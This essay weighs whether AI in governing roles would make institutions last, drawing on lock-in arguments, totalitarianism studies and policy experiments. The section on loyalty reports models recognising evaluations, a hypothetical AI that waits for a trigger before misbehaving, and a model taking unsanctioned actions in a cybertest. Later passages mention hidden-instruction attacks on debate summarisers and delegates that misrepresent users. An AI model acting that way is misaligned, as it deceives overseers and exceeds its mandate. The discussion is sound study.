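# Would AI systems in governing roles produce stable institutions? The arguments and the evidence from human history

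## What it means for an AI to govern, and what makes an institution stable

Governments have used computers to work out taxes and pensions for decades. They can now also use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can read a case file, compare arguments and draft a decision. Political scientists therefore have a practical reason to ask an old science fiction question: would institutions last if AI systems made their collective decisions? The answer depends on how much decision-making people hand over and on what "last" means, both of which are easy to leave vague.

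A governing role is a position whose holder advises on, makes or enforces decisions that bind a whole group. The group may be a country, a town, a company or a population of AI programs. An AI system needs neither a mind nor legal personhood to hold such a role. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems already act as a fourth power in society, beside the people, the state and business, and calls this a "functional, not ontological, claim". Its evidence is that such systems screen job applicants and settle loan applications with little human involvement. One may doubt that they are a fourth power, since a bank can switch off its loan software, and still accept the functional standard, which judges a system's role in government by the decisions it in fact makes.

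### Five steps of delegation

In the mildest form of delegation, an AI advises an official. For example, an AI might sort ten thousand public comments on a draft law into themes and summarise them for a minister. The minister still decides, but the summary determines much of what the minister knows about the comments. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2025) includes uses of this sort among its 200 cases, along with disaster forecasts and chatbots that answer citizens' queries.

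An AI that administers fixed rules goes a step further, because it handles cases without a clerk. To pay child benefit, for example, a program takes the number and ages of a family's children, looks up the rate and makes the payment. In Germany, section 35a of the administrative procedure act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only where a legal provision permits it and the case leaves no latitude. Latitude here means either freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, or room to judge whether a vague condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suited to a civil service post.

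An AI that decides cases with discretion crosses that limit. In an asylum office, for example, an AI might question the applicant, judge whether the fear of persecution is credible, and grant or refuse protection. No table of rates settles such a case. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), a review of research on AI and political representation, takes from the political scientists König and Wenzelburger two conditions under which automated decisions work well. The goal must be clear and stable, with a measure of success, and similar cases must recur often enough for a system to learn from them. Asylum claims don't fit either condition well. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, developers who train a model for good average performance accept worse results in rare situations to get better results in common ones, and the model may give no sign that it has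 met a rare one. Legislators grant discretion largely for the sake of unusual cases, so this weakness affects the cases where discretion is most needed. Human officials also handle unusual cases badly at times, so this is a reason to compare the two, not proof that the AI would do worse. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also point out that the American rules on delegation, giving reasons and judicial review still presuppose a human official.

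An AI that votes or legislates helps to make the rules themselves. The plainest example so far is SKAI, an AI on the board of directors of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state holding company. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI joined on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the seven meetings held during its term that year. The office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, in *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, called it an "independent digital board member with voting rights". But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all of them human, and lists SKAI separately. The government owns the company outright and elects the board, and the prime minister chairs it. SKAI has one of the eight votes. With everyone present and a simple majority deciding, its vote can at most turn a four-to-three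 majority into a tie. SKAI's seat is also only as secure as the company itself. Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, reported in December that the country was once again moving to overhaul the company, this time after a corruption scandal.

The last case is an AI that rules with no human able to overrule it. Suppose one system pays the police, runs the courts and holds the only keys to its own software, so that there would be nobody to carry out an order to switch it off. A constitution might give parliament a veto over such a system, but parliament might still be unable to enforce it.

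Power can move up these steps without any change in the law. SKAI's daily work is to advise the board by analysing the company's decisions since 2008. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* also sets a target for managers to take up to 70% of decisions with AI support within two years. Whether that support remains advice depends on how often managers disagree with it and whether they can tell when they should. Rymon summarises work by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on what happens when institutions put a person in charge of a machine. People tend to approve whatever the machine recommends, and over time they lose the skill to do the task themselves. They also have to supervise a system that was installed because it outperforms them. The verification gap is the difference between what a person formally decides and what that person can check, and when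 it is wide, an official with a veto may have very little power.

As of late 2026, nearly all rich countries use AI for advice and routine administration. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (OECD, 2026) counts 35 of 36 countries using it, most heavily in internal processes and public services. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes how governments are now moving from systems that answer questions to systems that act. The United Arab Emirates wants to transform half of its government operations within two years (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*). Voting for AI systems is still a novelty, and no state has an AI ruler that people cannot overrule. Albania has an AI "minister", but it works under a prime minister who promises that humans will keep making procurement decisions, according to the country's Media and Information Agency (*Modeli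 i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*).

### Principals, agents and the right to rule

Economists and political scientists describe delegation as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out and usually knows more about it. Voters delegate to a parliament, the parliament to a minister, and the minister to a department. At each step, the agent's better knowledge is the reason for delegating, but it also lets the agent pursue other ends unnoticed.

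The word "agent" has a second meaning. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and memory to take actions over time, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. An AI agent that runs a benefits office is an agent in both senses. If it delegates work to other AI agents, it also becomes a principal.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals that its makers or users intend. It more or less solves the principal's difficulty when there is a single principal with decent aims. But when a government rents its AI from a company, at least two groups of people are behind the system, and their intentions may differ. Alignment also doesn't make anyone's intentions good, so a perfectly aligned AI would carry out a dictator's.

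Legitimacy also has two meanings. Philosophers mostly use the word for the right to rule, and sociologists use it for people's belief that a ruler has that right. The belief can be mistaken. People may accept a usurper as their rightful ruler, or half the country may think an honestly elected government stole the election. A regime's survival depends mostly on the belief, because people who hold it obey without being forced. Whether they ought to obey depends on whether the ruler actually has the right, which popularity cannot establish.

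### Three meanings of "stable"

An institution, such as a court, a currency or a parliament, is a lasting set of rules and offices that shapes how people or AI agents act together. Institutions outlive the people in them, so a court continues to hear cases after a judge retires. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes bureaucracies, markets and democracies as "social technologies" that make large societies manageable by simplifying them. A price reduces everything about the making of a loaf of bread to one number, and a census similarly simplifies a population. The simplification always loses detail, and the loss often hurts people with little power. The essay treats AI as another way of compressing information, which may reinforce the older ones, reshape them or replace them. It also dismisses forecasts of superhuman AI as myth, but its account of institutions does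 not depend on that claim.

Stability is an institution's tendency to keep working through shocks and changes of personnel. It has no bearing on whether the institution is good, since slavery, for example, was stable across much of the ancient world.

Goodness aside, calling a regime stable can mean that it lasts a long time, that it recovers from shocks, or that it resists all change. A regime can have some of these qualities and lack others, as Japan did under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603. They held power for more than 250 years and resisted change as a matter of policy. In the 1630s they forbade their subjects to travel abroad, and they soon confined European trade to a single Dutch post at Nagasaki. Their government survived familiar shocks such as famines and peasant revolts, but it could not recover from one its rules did not provide for. In 1853 an American squadron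 arrived in the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, to demand relations with the outside world, and within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen. The English Parliament, by contrast, recovered from a civil war, a military purge and Cromwell's rule, and who sits in it and who elects it have changed almost completely since 1640.

Parliament was capable of self-correction, meaning that it could notice its own errors and change its rules without breaking down. The shogunate had too little of this ability. Elections, appeal courts and amendment clauses all help institutions correct themselves. The opposite extreme is lock-in, when some important feature of society has become very unlikely ever to change. Lock-in would often be bad, but a permanent end to slavery would also be a case of it. Self-correction and lock-in can coexist. Germany's constitution lets parliament amend most of its articles by a two-thirds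 majority but forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, so it fixes one feature to keep the rest open to correction.

Some of these meanings of stability are easier to observe than others. Rigidity is visible immediately in the rules, recovery only after a shock, and longevity only after a long time. No AI has held a governing role long enough to show longevity, so arguments about AI government rely heavily on simulations and the history of human regimes.

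### Four views, and where they part

Opinion on what AI government would be like falls into roughly four views, and a person can hold more than one of them.

1. AI could make institutions far more durable than any before, because software does not age or die and can keep to its instructions indefinitely.
2. AI would govern better than people do, with more knowledge and less corruption.
3. Rule by AI would lack authority, or would empty human institutions by leaving their forms in place while people lost the power and the habit of running them.
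4. Small design choices would decide the outcome, a view that owes much to simulated towns whose inhabitants are all AI agents.

A design choice is any decision that a system's makers could have made differently, such as which model to use, what instructions to give it or which voting rule to adopt. How much these choices matter affects all the other views. If changing the voting rule can make a lasting society of AI agents collapse, then the general claim that AI government is stable is not very informative, because stability depends on the design. General forecasts become worth making if very different designs produce similar results. Path dependence is an intermediate possibility, in which an early choice becomes hard to reverse and so shapes what follows. Even a minor early choice could then matter a great deal.

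The claim about durability also rests on a theory of why regimes fall. Regimes can fall because rulers die, heirs fight or generals defect, and an AI might remove some of these causes. It would do much less about a lost war or an empty treasury. The claim therefore depends on how much each cause contributes, which is a question for historians more than for computer scientists.

Another question is whether those who delegate keep power. Kings have relied on ministers and generals who knew more than they did, and some of those kings became figureheads. If this was common, an AI that advises a government could come to rule it without anyone having chosen that. The fear that institutions would keep their form but lose their power is much weaker if such cases were rare or had causes that a careful government could avoid.

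Whether AI would improve government depends heavily on whether its wrong decisions get corrected. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials decide 5% of cases wrongly and an AI only 2%. Suppose also that appeals correct four in five of the officials' errors but only one in ten of the AI's, because citizens cannot see what went wrong and staff trust the machine. Then 1% of the officials' cases end with a wrong result, compared with 1.8% of the AI's, even though the AI made fewer errors to begin with. A low error rate alone therefore cannot establish that AI governs better.

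If people turn out to be poor at correcting AI systems, other AI systems might do it for them. Constitutions divide power among officials on the assumption that a judge and a minister will have different interests and make different mistakes. Copies of one AI model may not differ in this way. Their common origin exposes them to shared failure, an error that many copies make at once. Whether AI systems can check one another depends on how different they are, and on whether they would report each other's errors or go along with them.

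## The view that AI could make institutions last far longer than human ones

Every human institution has to replace its staff. The founders of a court can write down what they want from it, but a century later the people reading the document will have their own interests and at best a rough idea of what the founders meant. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AI could end this dependence on successors. The paper assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It concludes that people who wanted an institution to last could use AGI to make it pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

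### The argument in four steps

The argument needs four premises:

1. An institution can store a detailed account of its values without losing any of it.
2. Its builders can make AI systems that faithfully carry out those values.
3. The institution can stop these systems from drifting away from the values as they learn.
4. If the institution already dominates the world, nobody else can disrupt it.

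Paper constitutions can survive for centuries, but a text gives little guidance on questions its writers did not foresee. The writers of the Bible, for example, left no opinion on embryo research, and nobody can ask them now. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind as well as a text. The founders might spend a long time explaining their aims to an AI and testing it on borderline cases. Or they might use whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technique for running a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. Later generations could then put new questions to the stored mind. This mind could hold almost any values, from keeping collective decisions democratic to making everyone revere a particular religion.

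The second premise is alignment, which the paper treats as unsolved but probably solvable. Its argument requires less of alignment than many writers on AI do. The systems would only need to be human-level. A dominant institution could forbid rival AI, so its own systems would not have to be competitive, and its engineers could study each one at great length before trusting it. The systems also would not have to share the founders' values exactly. For example, an AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction would have to stop every flagrant violation, but it could disagree with its makers about a marginal case. Human officials are also a fairly low standard for comparison, because they have their own desires, such as status and survival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this point to regimes, arguing that they could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from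 AI supporters than from human ones.

Perfect storage does not establish the third premise, because an AI that runs an institution has to keep learning. If its values are a messy mix of habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, new experience might change them. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving little power to systems that have learned a lot. For routine work, the institution would often restart its AI from a tested state. For a major decision, it would start several unaltered copies of the original, brief them in different ways, and let them confer and take a majority vote. An AI engineer that needed long experience would work under copies with much less, which would have to approve each new design. If some argument kept turning copies against the founding values, the institution could keep it from all its systems. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological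 progress.

The last premise applies to what the paper calls a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic power, as many aligned AI systems as it wants, and the aim of staying in charge. The paper argues that such an institution would escape the invasions, leaders' deaths, technological upheavals and rebellions that ended earlier regimes. It could keep copies of everything it needed all over the Earth, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy it. The paper cites an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse from natural causes. At that rate, a civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But most of this risk comes from pandemics and from asteroids and volcanoes that darken the sky, which would do little harm to nuclear-powered machines.

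The institution could guard against human enemies by assigning an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year per person watched. Computing prices have historically fallen at least sixfold per decade, and two more decades at that pace would cut the annual cost to about $2,400. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it kept others from building rival weapons or leaving to found a rival society in space. They are less sure about hacking, which might be more dangerous in a world with a single centre of power. They also make an exception for alien civilisations, which could be stronger than anything on Earth.

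### Feasibility and likelihood

Finnveden and colleagues call their premises about storage and disruption "solid" and those about alignment and drift "somewhat less certain". They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up growth and new technology. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they treat 20% as a cautious minimum for that probability.

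These figures describe what people could build if a large majority of the world's powers agreed to it. The paper takes no firm position on whether anyone would. Perhaps almost nobody would set up an institution that they could never change. The paper does give one statistical reason to expect lock-in eventually. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that it cannot leave, it will almost certainly enter one in the end. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year, the probability is 63% after a thousand years and over 99.99% after ten thousand. But this argument depends heavily on the chance being fixed. A society that understood the danger might keep reducing the chance, and the total probability could then stay well below certainty.

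The philosopher William MacAskill goes further and argues that lock-in may happen, perhaps soon. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) uses "value lock-in" for an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, either a world government or a dominating AGI that follows fixed rules could bring it about. MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* calls it contentious to claim that societies are flexible at first and rigid later. In Forethought's 2025 essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill counts institutions enforced by AGI among the events "fairly likely to occur within our lifetimes". In his own summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he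 is "not very confident" that such events will occur, but thinks them likely enough to justify work on steering them.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Majority voting is the paper's main protection against random error, and the mathematics behind it is simple. Suppose that three copies of an AI judge the same question, and that each has a probability of 0.01 of getting it wrong. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

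3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With five copies, at least three have to err:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

Adding two copies therefore makes a wrong decision about thirty times rarer. Over a million years, an institution that made one crucial decision a year would get about 10,000 wrong with a single judge, 300 with three judges and ten with five. With nine judges, the chance of even one mistake in that time would be about one in eighty.

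Engineers can protect stored data and long computations in the same way, by adding redundant hardware. The amount needed to keep the error rate constant grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a computation of a billion billion steps needs only about twice as much as one of a billion.

All of this assumes that the copies err independently, because otherwise one cannot simply multiply their probabilities of error. Finnveden and colleagues defend the assumption for small hardware faults, where it seems fair because a stray fault in one memory chip has no effect on a chip in another city. It is much harder to defend for judgements, since copies with the same training will tend to be persuaded by the same bad argument. If one case in a thousand misled every copy, the majority would be wrong in at least one case in a thousand, however many copies voted. The paper recommends voting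 as a safeguard only against drift that is "effectively random". An institution would have to rely on testing and supervision to counter drift that pushes all the copies in one direction.

### Whether the systems would stay loyal

Finnveden and colleagues describe tests in which an institution would simulate crises and opportunities for betrayal to see how its AI behaves. Such tests are much less useful if the AI behaves well only because it recognises them. Recent models can often recognise a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Finnveden and colleagues anticipated this problem, and argue that testers at least as capable as the AI could find and remove any clue it could notice. But they concede that some situations are impossible to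 fake. For example, nobody can at present factorise certain very large numbers, so a disloyal AI could wait until it saw the factors of one before misbehaving. To catch such an AI, the institution would need tools for reading its internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think it "more likely than not" that a patient institution could develop AI transparent enough for this.

Builders also cannot take the second premise for granted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a cybersecurity test in which a model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Evidence about current models does not refute a claim about what a rich and patient institution could eventually do, but it lowers the chance that such an institution could be set up safely soon after AGI arrives. If alignment fails, the paper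 predicts that misaligned AI systems will end up in control, which would not be a return to ordinary human politics.

Drift might become less of a problem as models mature. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model's traits consolidate at some point, after which its refusals and preferences resist ordinary steering and only large changes to its parameters can reverse them. If this is right, bad values would be as hard to remove as good ones. But it is still a hypothesis, and it concerns resistance to things like reworded prompts and small amounts of retraining, which is very different from stability over centuries in office.

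The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI values would be stable at all. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his reply to MacAskill on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that firms, cities and nations are also more or less immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but "it consistently rots". This seems to be a correct objection to the claim that immortality brings stable values. It is weaker against *AGI and Lock-in*, because a nation cannot restart its officials from a backup made at its founding. However, the remark about software does apply to the paper's proposal. An old program's files are usually intact, and the program fails because the machines and other programs around it have changed. Stored values could fail in the same way. A restarted copy would have to learn about the new world before it could judge anything in it, and somebody would have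 to decide what to tell it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that copies could advise on how to brief other copies, and that the institution could choose a safe, second-best option when they still disagreed. That might work for a rare dilemma, but a society that changed quickly would produce dilemmas all the time. The institution would therefore have a strong motive to slow down change in everyone else's lives.

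The proposed remedy for drift could also block improvements in judgement. Suppose that the British parliament of 1832, whose Reform Act gave the vote only to "male persons", had stored its idea of representative government in an AI. By 1928, when British women won the vote on the same terms as men, a copy that had followed the debate might well have approved. A fresh copy from 1832, supervising the first, would probably have reported this as drift. Comparison with the original shows that a judgement has changed, but not whether it has become worse. Self-correction usually requires better-informed people to overrule less-informed ones, but this method lets a less-informed copy overrule a better-informed one. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would block changes that come from moral reflection along with unwanted ones, and hope that many institutions would choose to allow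 the former.

### Totalitarian rule and the problem of succession

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived mostly by luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and communist rule was very secure while they were starving millions of people. Their regimes failed to ensure that equally ruthless leaders succeeded them. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let markets back into China, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he could not control. Caplan thinks a Politburo that considered only hardliners for the leadership could have avoided the Soviet collapse.

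Caplan argues that new leaders softened largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from the outside world, but it would then fall behind its neighbours until they were strong enough to remove it. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours to envy or fear, so it could safely stagnate. Caplan therefore worries most about any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and any movement towards world government. Better surveillance worries him less, because these regimes could already control dissidents, and the real threat to them came from secret sceptics inside the party. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admitted to a good deal of guesswork.

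Caplan discusses technologies, such as brain scans and genetic tests, that might keep sceptics out of the party. An AI ruler would remove the risk of a sceptical successor more directly, because nobody would have to succeed it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns for this reason that AI could keep an oppressive regime unchanged for millennia. But an AI that merely served a dictator would not be enough, because the dictator's heir would inherit it and could give it new orders. To keep the regime's values from changing, the dictator would have to give the AI authority to disobey the heir, and perhaps to disobey the dictator too after a change of heart. Many rulers would hesitate to do that. Caplan's historical evidence also comes from very few cases, and he acknowledges this by counting the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. His theory supports the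 claim that AI could make a tyranny last longer, but not any estimate of how much longer.

### Whether lasting institutions would be desirable

One argument against such stability is that it could preserve moral errors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks readers to imagine AI systems trained on the attitudes of the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have seen as a problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues more generally that values built into governing systems persist after moral understanding has moved beyond them. Finnveden and colleagues also note that the constant resetting and testing used to keep AI systems stable might wrong those systems, if their interests matter morally.

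But people who care about basic rights or democracy usually want them to last. An institution that could reliably preserve them might also be the only way to permanently prevent a worse regime from locking itself in. The paper most favours an institution that resists all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. The German constitution already works somewhat like this, but it depends on judges and politicians who may one day stop defending it.

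MacAskill's position is close to this one. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which he says he would rather remove the risk of value lock-in altogether, but if lock-in has to come, he wants the values to be open-minded and "morally exploratory". According to Stein's *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, his reason is that later generations will probably have more insight than we do. MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", many centuries of safety in which people could debate how to live before doing anything irreversible. He accepts that this is paradoxical, because people would have to lock in some institutions to keep the rest open.

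Hanson thinks that a power strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, would also be strong enough to impose its own values, and he complains that MacAskill does not consider this risk. He suspects that many people who want such a power believe they already know the best values and fear that these would lose in open competition. Caplan similarly warns that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes may be helping to bring about totalitarianism. MacAskill's book partly answers this by arguing that competition isn't safe either. If nothing limited it, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would win, and they could then become locked in.

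Both dangers seem real, and which is greater depends on how closely a protective institution can keep to its task. Enforcing a ban on a weapon is a comparatively narrow task. Guaranteeing democracy is much broader, because an AI would have to judge which elections were free, who was entitled to vote, and whether a popular amendment had gone too far. Whoever wrote its original instructions would influence all those judgements long after they had died.

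## The view that AI would govern better, and the objection from local knowledge

A lasting institution is only worth having if it governs well. Many people who would hand decisions to AI care mainly about results. They argue that ministers have little time, know little about most of what they decide, and have careers to protect. Suppose an AI could divide a country's health budget so that a thousand fewer people died each year. Anyone who wanted ministers to keep the decision would have to explain why human control was worth a thousand lives a year. On this view, the AI could make errors and be biased, as long as it did less harm than the officials it replaced.

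### Sætra's magical decision box

The political theorist Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, puts the case in three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what these are.
2. It should adopt the policies that do best by this standard.
3. In some areas, such as engineering and economic policy, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies.

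If all three are true, AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. Technocracy usually means rule by technical experts. In Sætra's version, citizens or their politicians still choose society's goals, and the AI only chooses the means.

Sætra did not think that the AI of 2020 met the third premise, and he regards his argument as void until some AI does. To set doubts about the technology aside, he imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns decisions. Rigorous tests show that it makes much better policy than human experts, and nobody has found a major error. He asks whether a society should use the box even though nobody can work out how it reaches its decisions.

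Sætra considers five objections. One comes from Aristotle, who thought people fulfil their nature by taking part in politics. Sætra answers that most citizens take little part now, and that a debate about basic values might be easier to join than one about tax law. A related objection is that people will not accept a government in which they have no share. He replies that everyone would have an equal say over values, and that some philosophers, such as Hobbes, base legitimacy on security instead of participation. He also cites WeBuildAI, a project in which the people affected helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. The result was more efficient, and people thought it fairer.

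Others object that a machine without morality should not make decisions about people's welfare. Sætra thinks this objection is too broad, since it would also rule out self-driving cars and even automatic brake assistance. He adds that such a machine cannot be corrupt either. Some complain that nobody can follow the AI's reasoning, but he argues that politicians cannot follow their economists' reasoning either, and judge them by results. He suggests that either the AI's makers or a human council that supervises it should answer for its mistakes.

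His conclusion holds only if people keep control of the goals and have a backup in case the AI fails. Covid-19, for example, made many systems less reliable because they had learned from normal behaviour. Somebody must also supervise the AI's makers, who usually want to make a profit and whose values may end up in the system.

These replies are fairly good, but the argument depends on separating goals from means, which is hard. Rymon's example is predictive policing, which may reduce crime but also weaken civil liberties. A society can agree that it values both safety and liberty without having decided how much liberty to give up to prevent one burglary. Much of politics is argument about such trade-offs. If citizens had to settle all of them, they would be making most of the policy themselves. If the AI settled them, it would be choosing goals, and its record of achieving the goals it was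 given would not be evidence that it chose well. Sætra later sounded more cautious. In the Pondering AI interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he accepted that democracies always contain some technocracy but advised against going "all out".

### A delegate for every citizen

An AI might instead learn the exchange rates from each citizen individually. This is roughly the idea of "augmented democracy", which the physicist César Hidalgo introduced in 2018. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) explains that candidates offer bundles of policies, so a voter who likes one candidate's taxes and another's schools has to give up one of them. A software delegate that knew the voter's opinions could support each policy separately. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) extends the idea to direct democracy, where every citizen would own an AI agent that read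 each bill and voted as its owner would wish.

Gudiño-Rosero, Hidalgo and a third researcher tested whether language models can predict such wishes. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between random pairs drawn from 67 policies in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on some of these choices and had them predict the rest. The models tended to do better than a simple rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's. That is a low standard for a delegate, because an agent could beat the rule and still vote the wrong way on the issue its owner cares about most.

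People seem to like such delegates moderately well. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each participant tried three methods, in random order. In one, they argued their own case in a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and argued for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Participants were most satisfied when they spoke for themselves (7.6 out of 10 on average), less satisfied with the delegate (6.9), and least satisfied with the single AI (6.1).

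The main reply to these proposals is that whoever designs the delegates gains power. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues measured each delegate's influence by how close the final budget came to what the person it represented wanted. Delegates had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Influence also depended on the underlying model. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least. A government that fixed the speaking order and chose the model supplier could therefore shift the outcome without altering anyone's stated wishes.

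Designers of online consultations already have this kind of power. Rymon recounts that during the Yellow Vest protests of 2019, the French government and the protesters ran rival consultations with the same company's software. The government's version allowed only four themes, and people couldn't debate proposals or see which ones were popular. The protesters' version had eight themes and let people argue, vote and see the rankings.

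Citizens could check their delegates by comparing some of the votes with their own opinions, but nobody would check thousands, so most votes would go unchecked. *Habermolt* (2026), a study of one such system, warns that agents which misrepresent their users could distort decisions while participation appears broad. Outsiders could also interfere. Gudiño-Rosero studies attacks that hide instructions in a contribution to a debate, so that the AI summarising the debate amplifies some opinions and suppresses others.

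### Two experiments with rules made by AI

The best-known attempt to have an AI design policy is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021). It simulated a small world in which four or ten AI workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. The workers differed in skill, and each learned by trial and error to earn as much as possible for as little labour as possible. An AI planner set income tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the workers. The planner also learned by trial and error, and in one version its goal was to maximise productivity multiplied by equality.

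The researchers compared its taxes with those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. For an income z, the formula gives the tax rate on the next unit earned as

T′(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight that society puts on extra money for people earning more than z, a measures how quickly incomes thin out above z, and e is the elasticity, or how strongly people reduce their income when tax rises. In a simple economy where each person made only one decision, the AI found almost the same taxes as the formula. In a more complex economy, productivity times equality was higher under the AI's taxes than under the formula's, by over 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten.

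The formula fell short because it assumes that people respond to tax independently of each other. When the planner raised the rate on the best builder, that builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorer workers who sold these materials also lost income. The elasticity was about 0.87 by a standard statistical estimate, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. If G is 0.2 and a is 1.5, the first value gives a tax rate of 38% and the second gives 15%. A planner with accurate records of everyone's income and tax could therefore still set the wrong rate if it misunderstood how people affect one another.

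The workers also avoided some tax by moving income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. The planner still outperformed the other tax systems. But Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, point out that the original study's planner took more than 50% at every income level and up to 80% from people on lower incomes, which few voters would accept. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's ranking above other tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on leaving out any behaviour that the simulation does not allow. The simulated workers could not emigrate or vote. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready for use in real policy.

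Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI to win votes so that they would not have to choose a measure of welfare. Four people played an investment game for real money. In each round, one "head" player received ten coins and three "tail" players received between two and ten each. Everyone decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution rule divided it among them.

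Three traditional rules show why this is difficult. Suppose the head player invests five of ten coins and each tail player invests both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins.

| Rule | Head player receives | Each tail player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins invested ("libertarian") | 8 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins invested ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 |

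When everyone gets an equal share, each player is tempted to invest nothing and live off the others. The libertarian rule rewards investment but preserves the original inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player gets back half of what they put in and has good reason to stop investing, which leaves less for everyone.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, and then trained an AI to design a rule that would win these imitators' votes. Its rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who invested less than about half of their coins. New human players tried this rule and a rival, and voted on which to use in a final paid round. The AI's rule won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. When inequality was greatest, it had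 no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 62% against human referees who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won.

This is evidence that an AI can design a rule that people like, at least in a small game. However, the players did not know which rule came from an AI. They voted based on how the game had gone for them, not on whether to live under an AI. Koster and colleagues say they do not support "AI government" and would have elected people put policies into effect.

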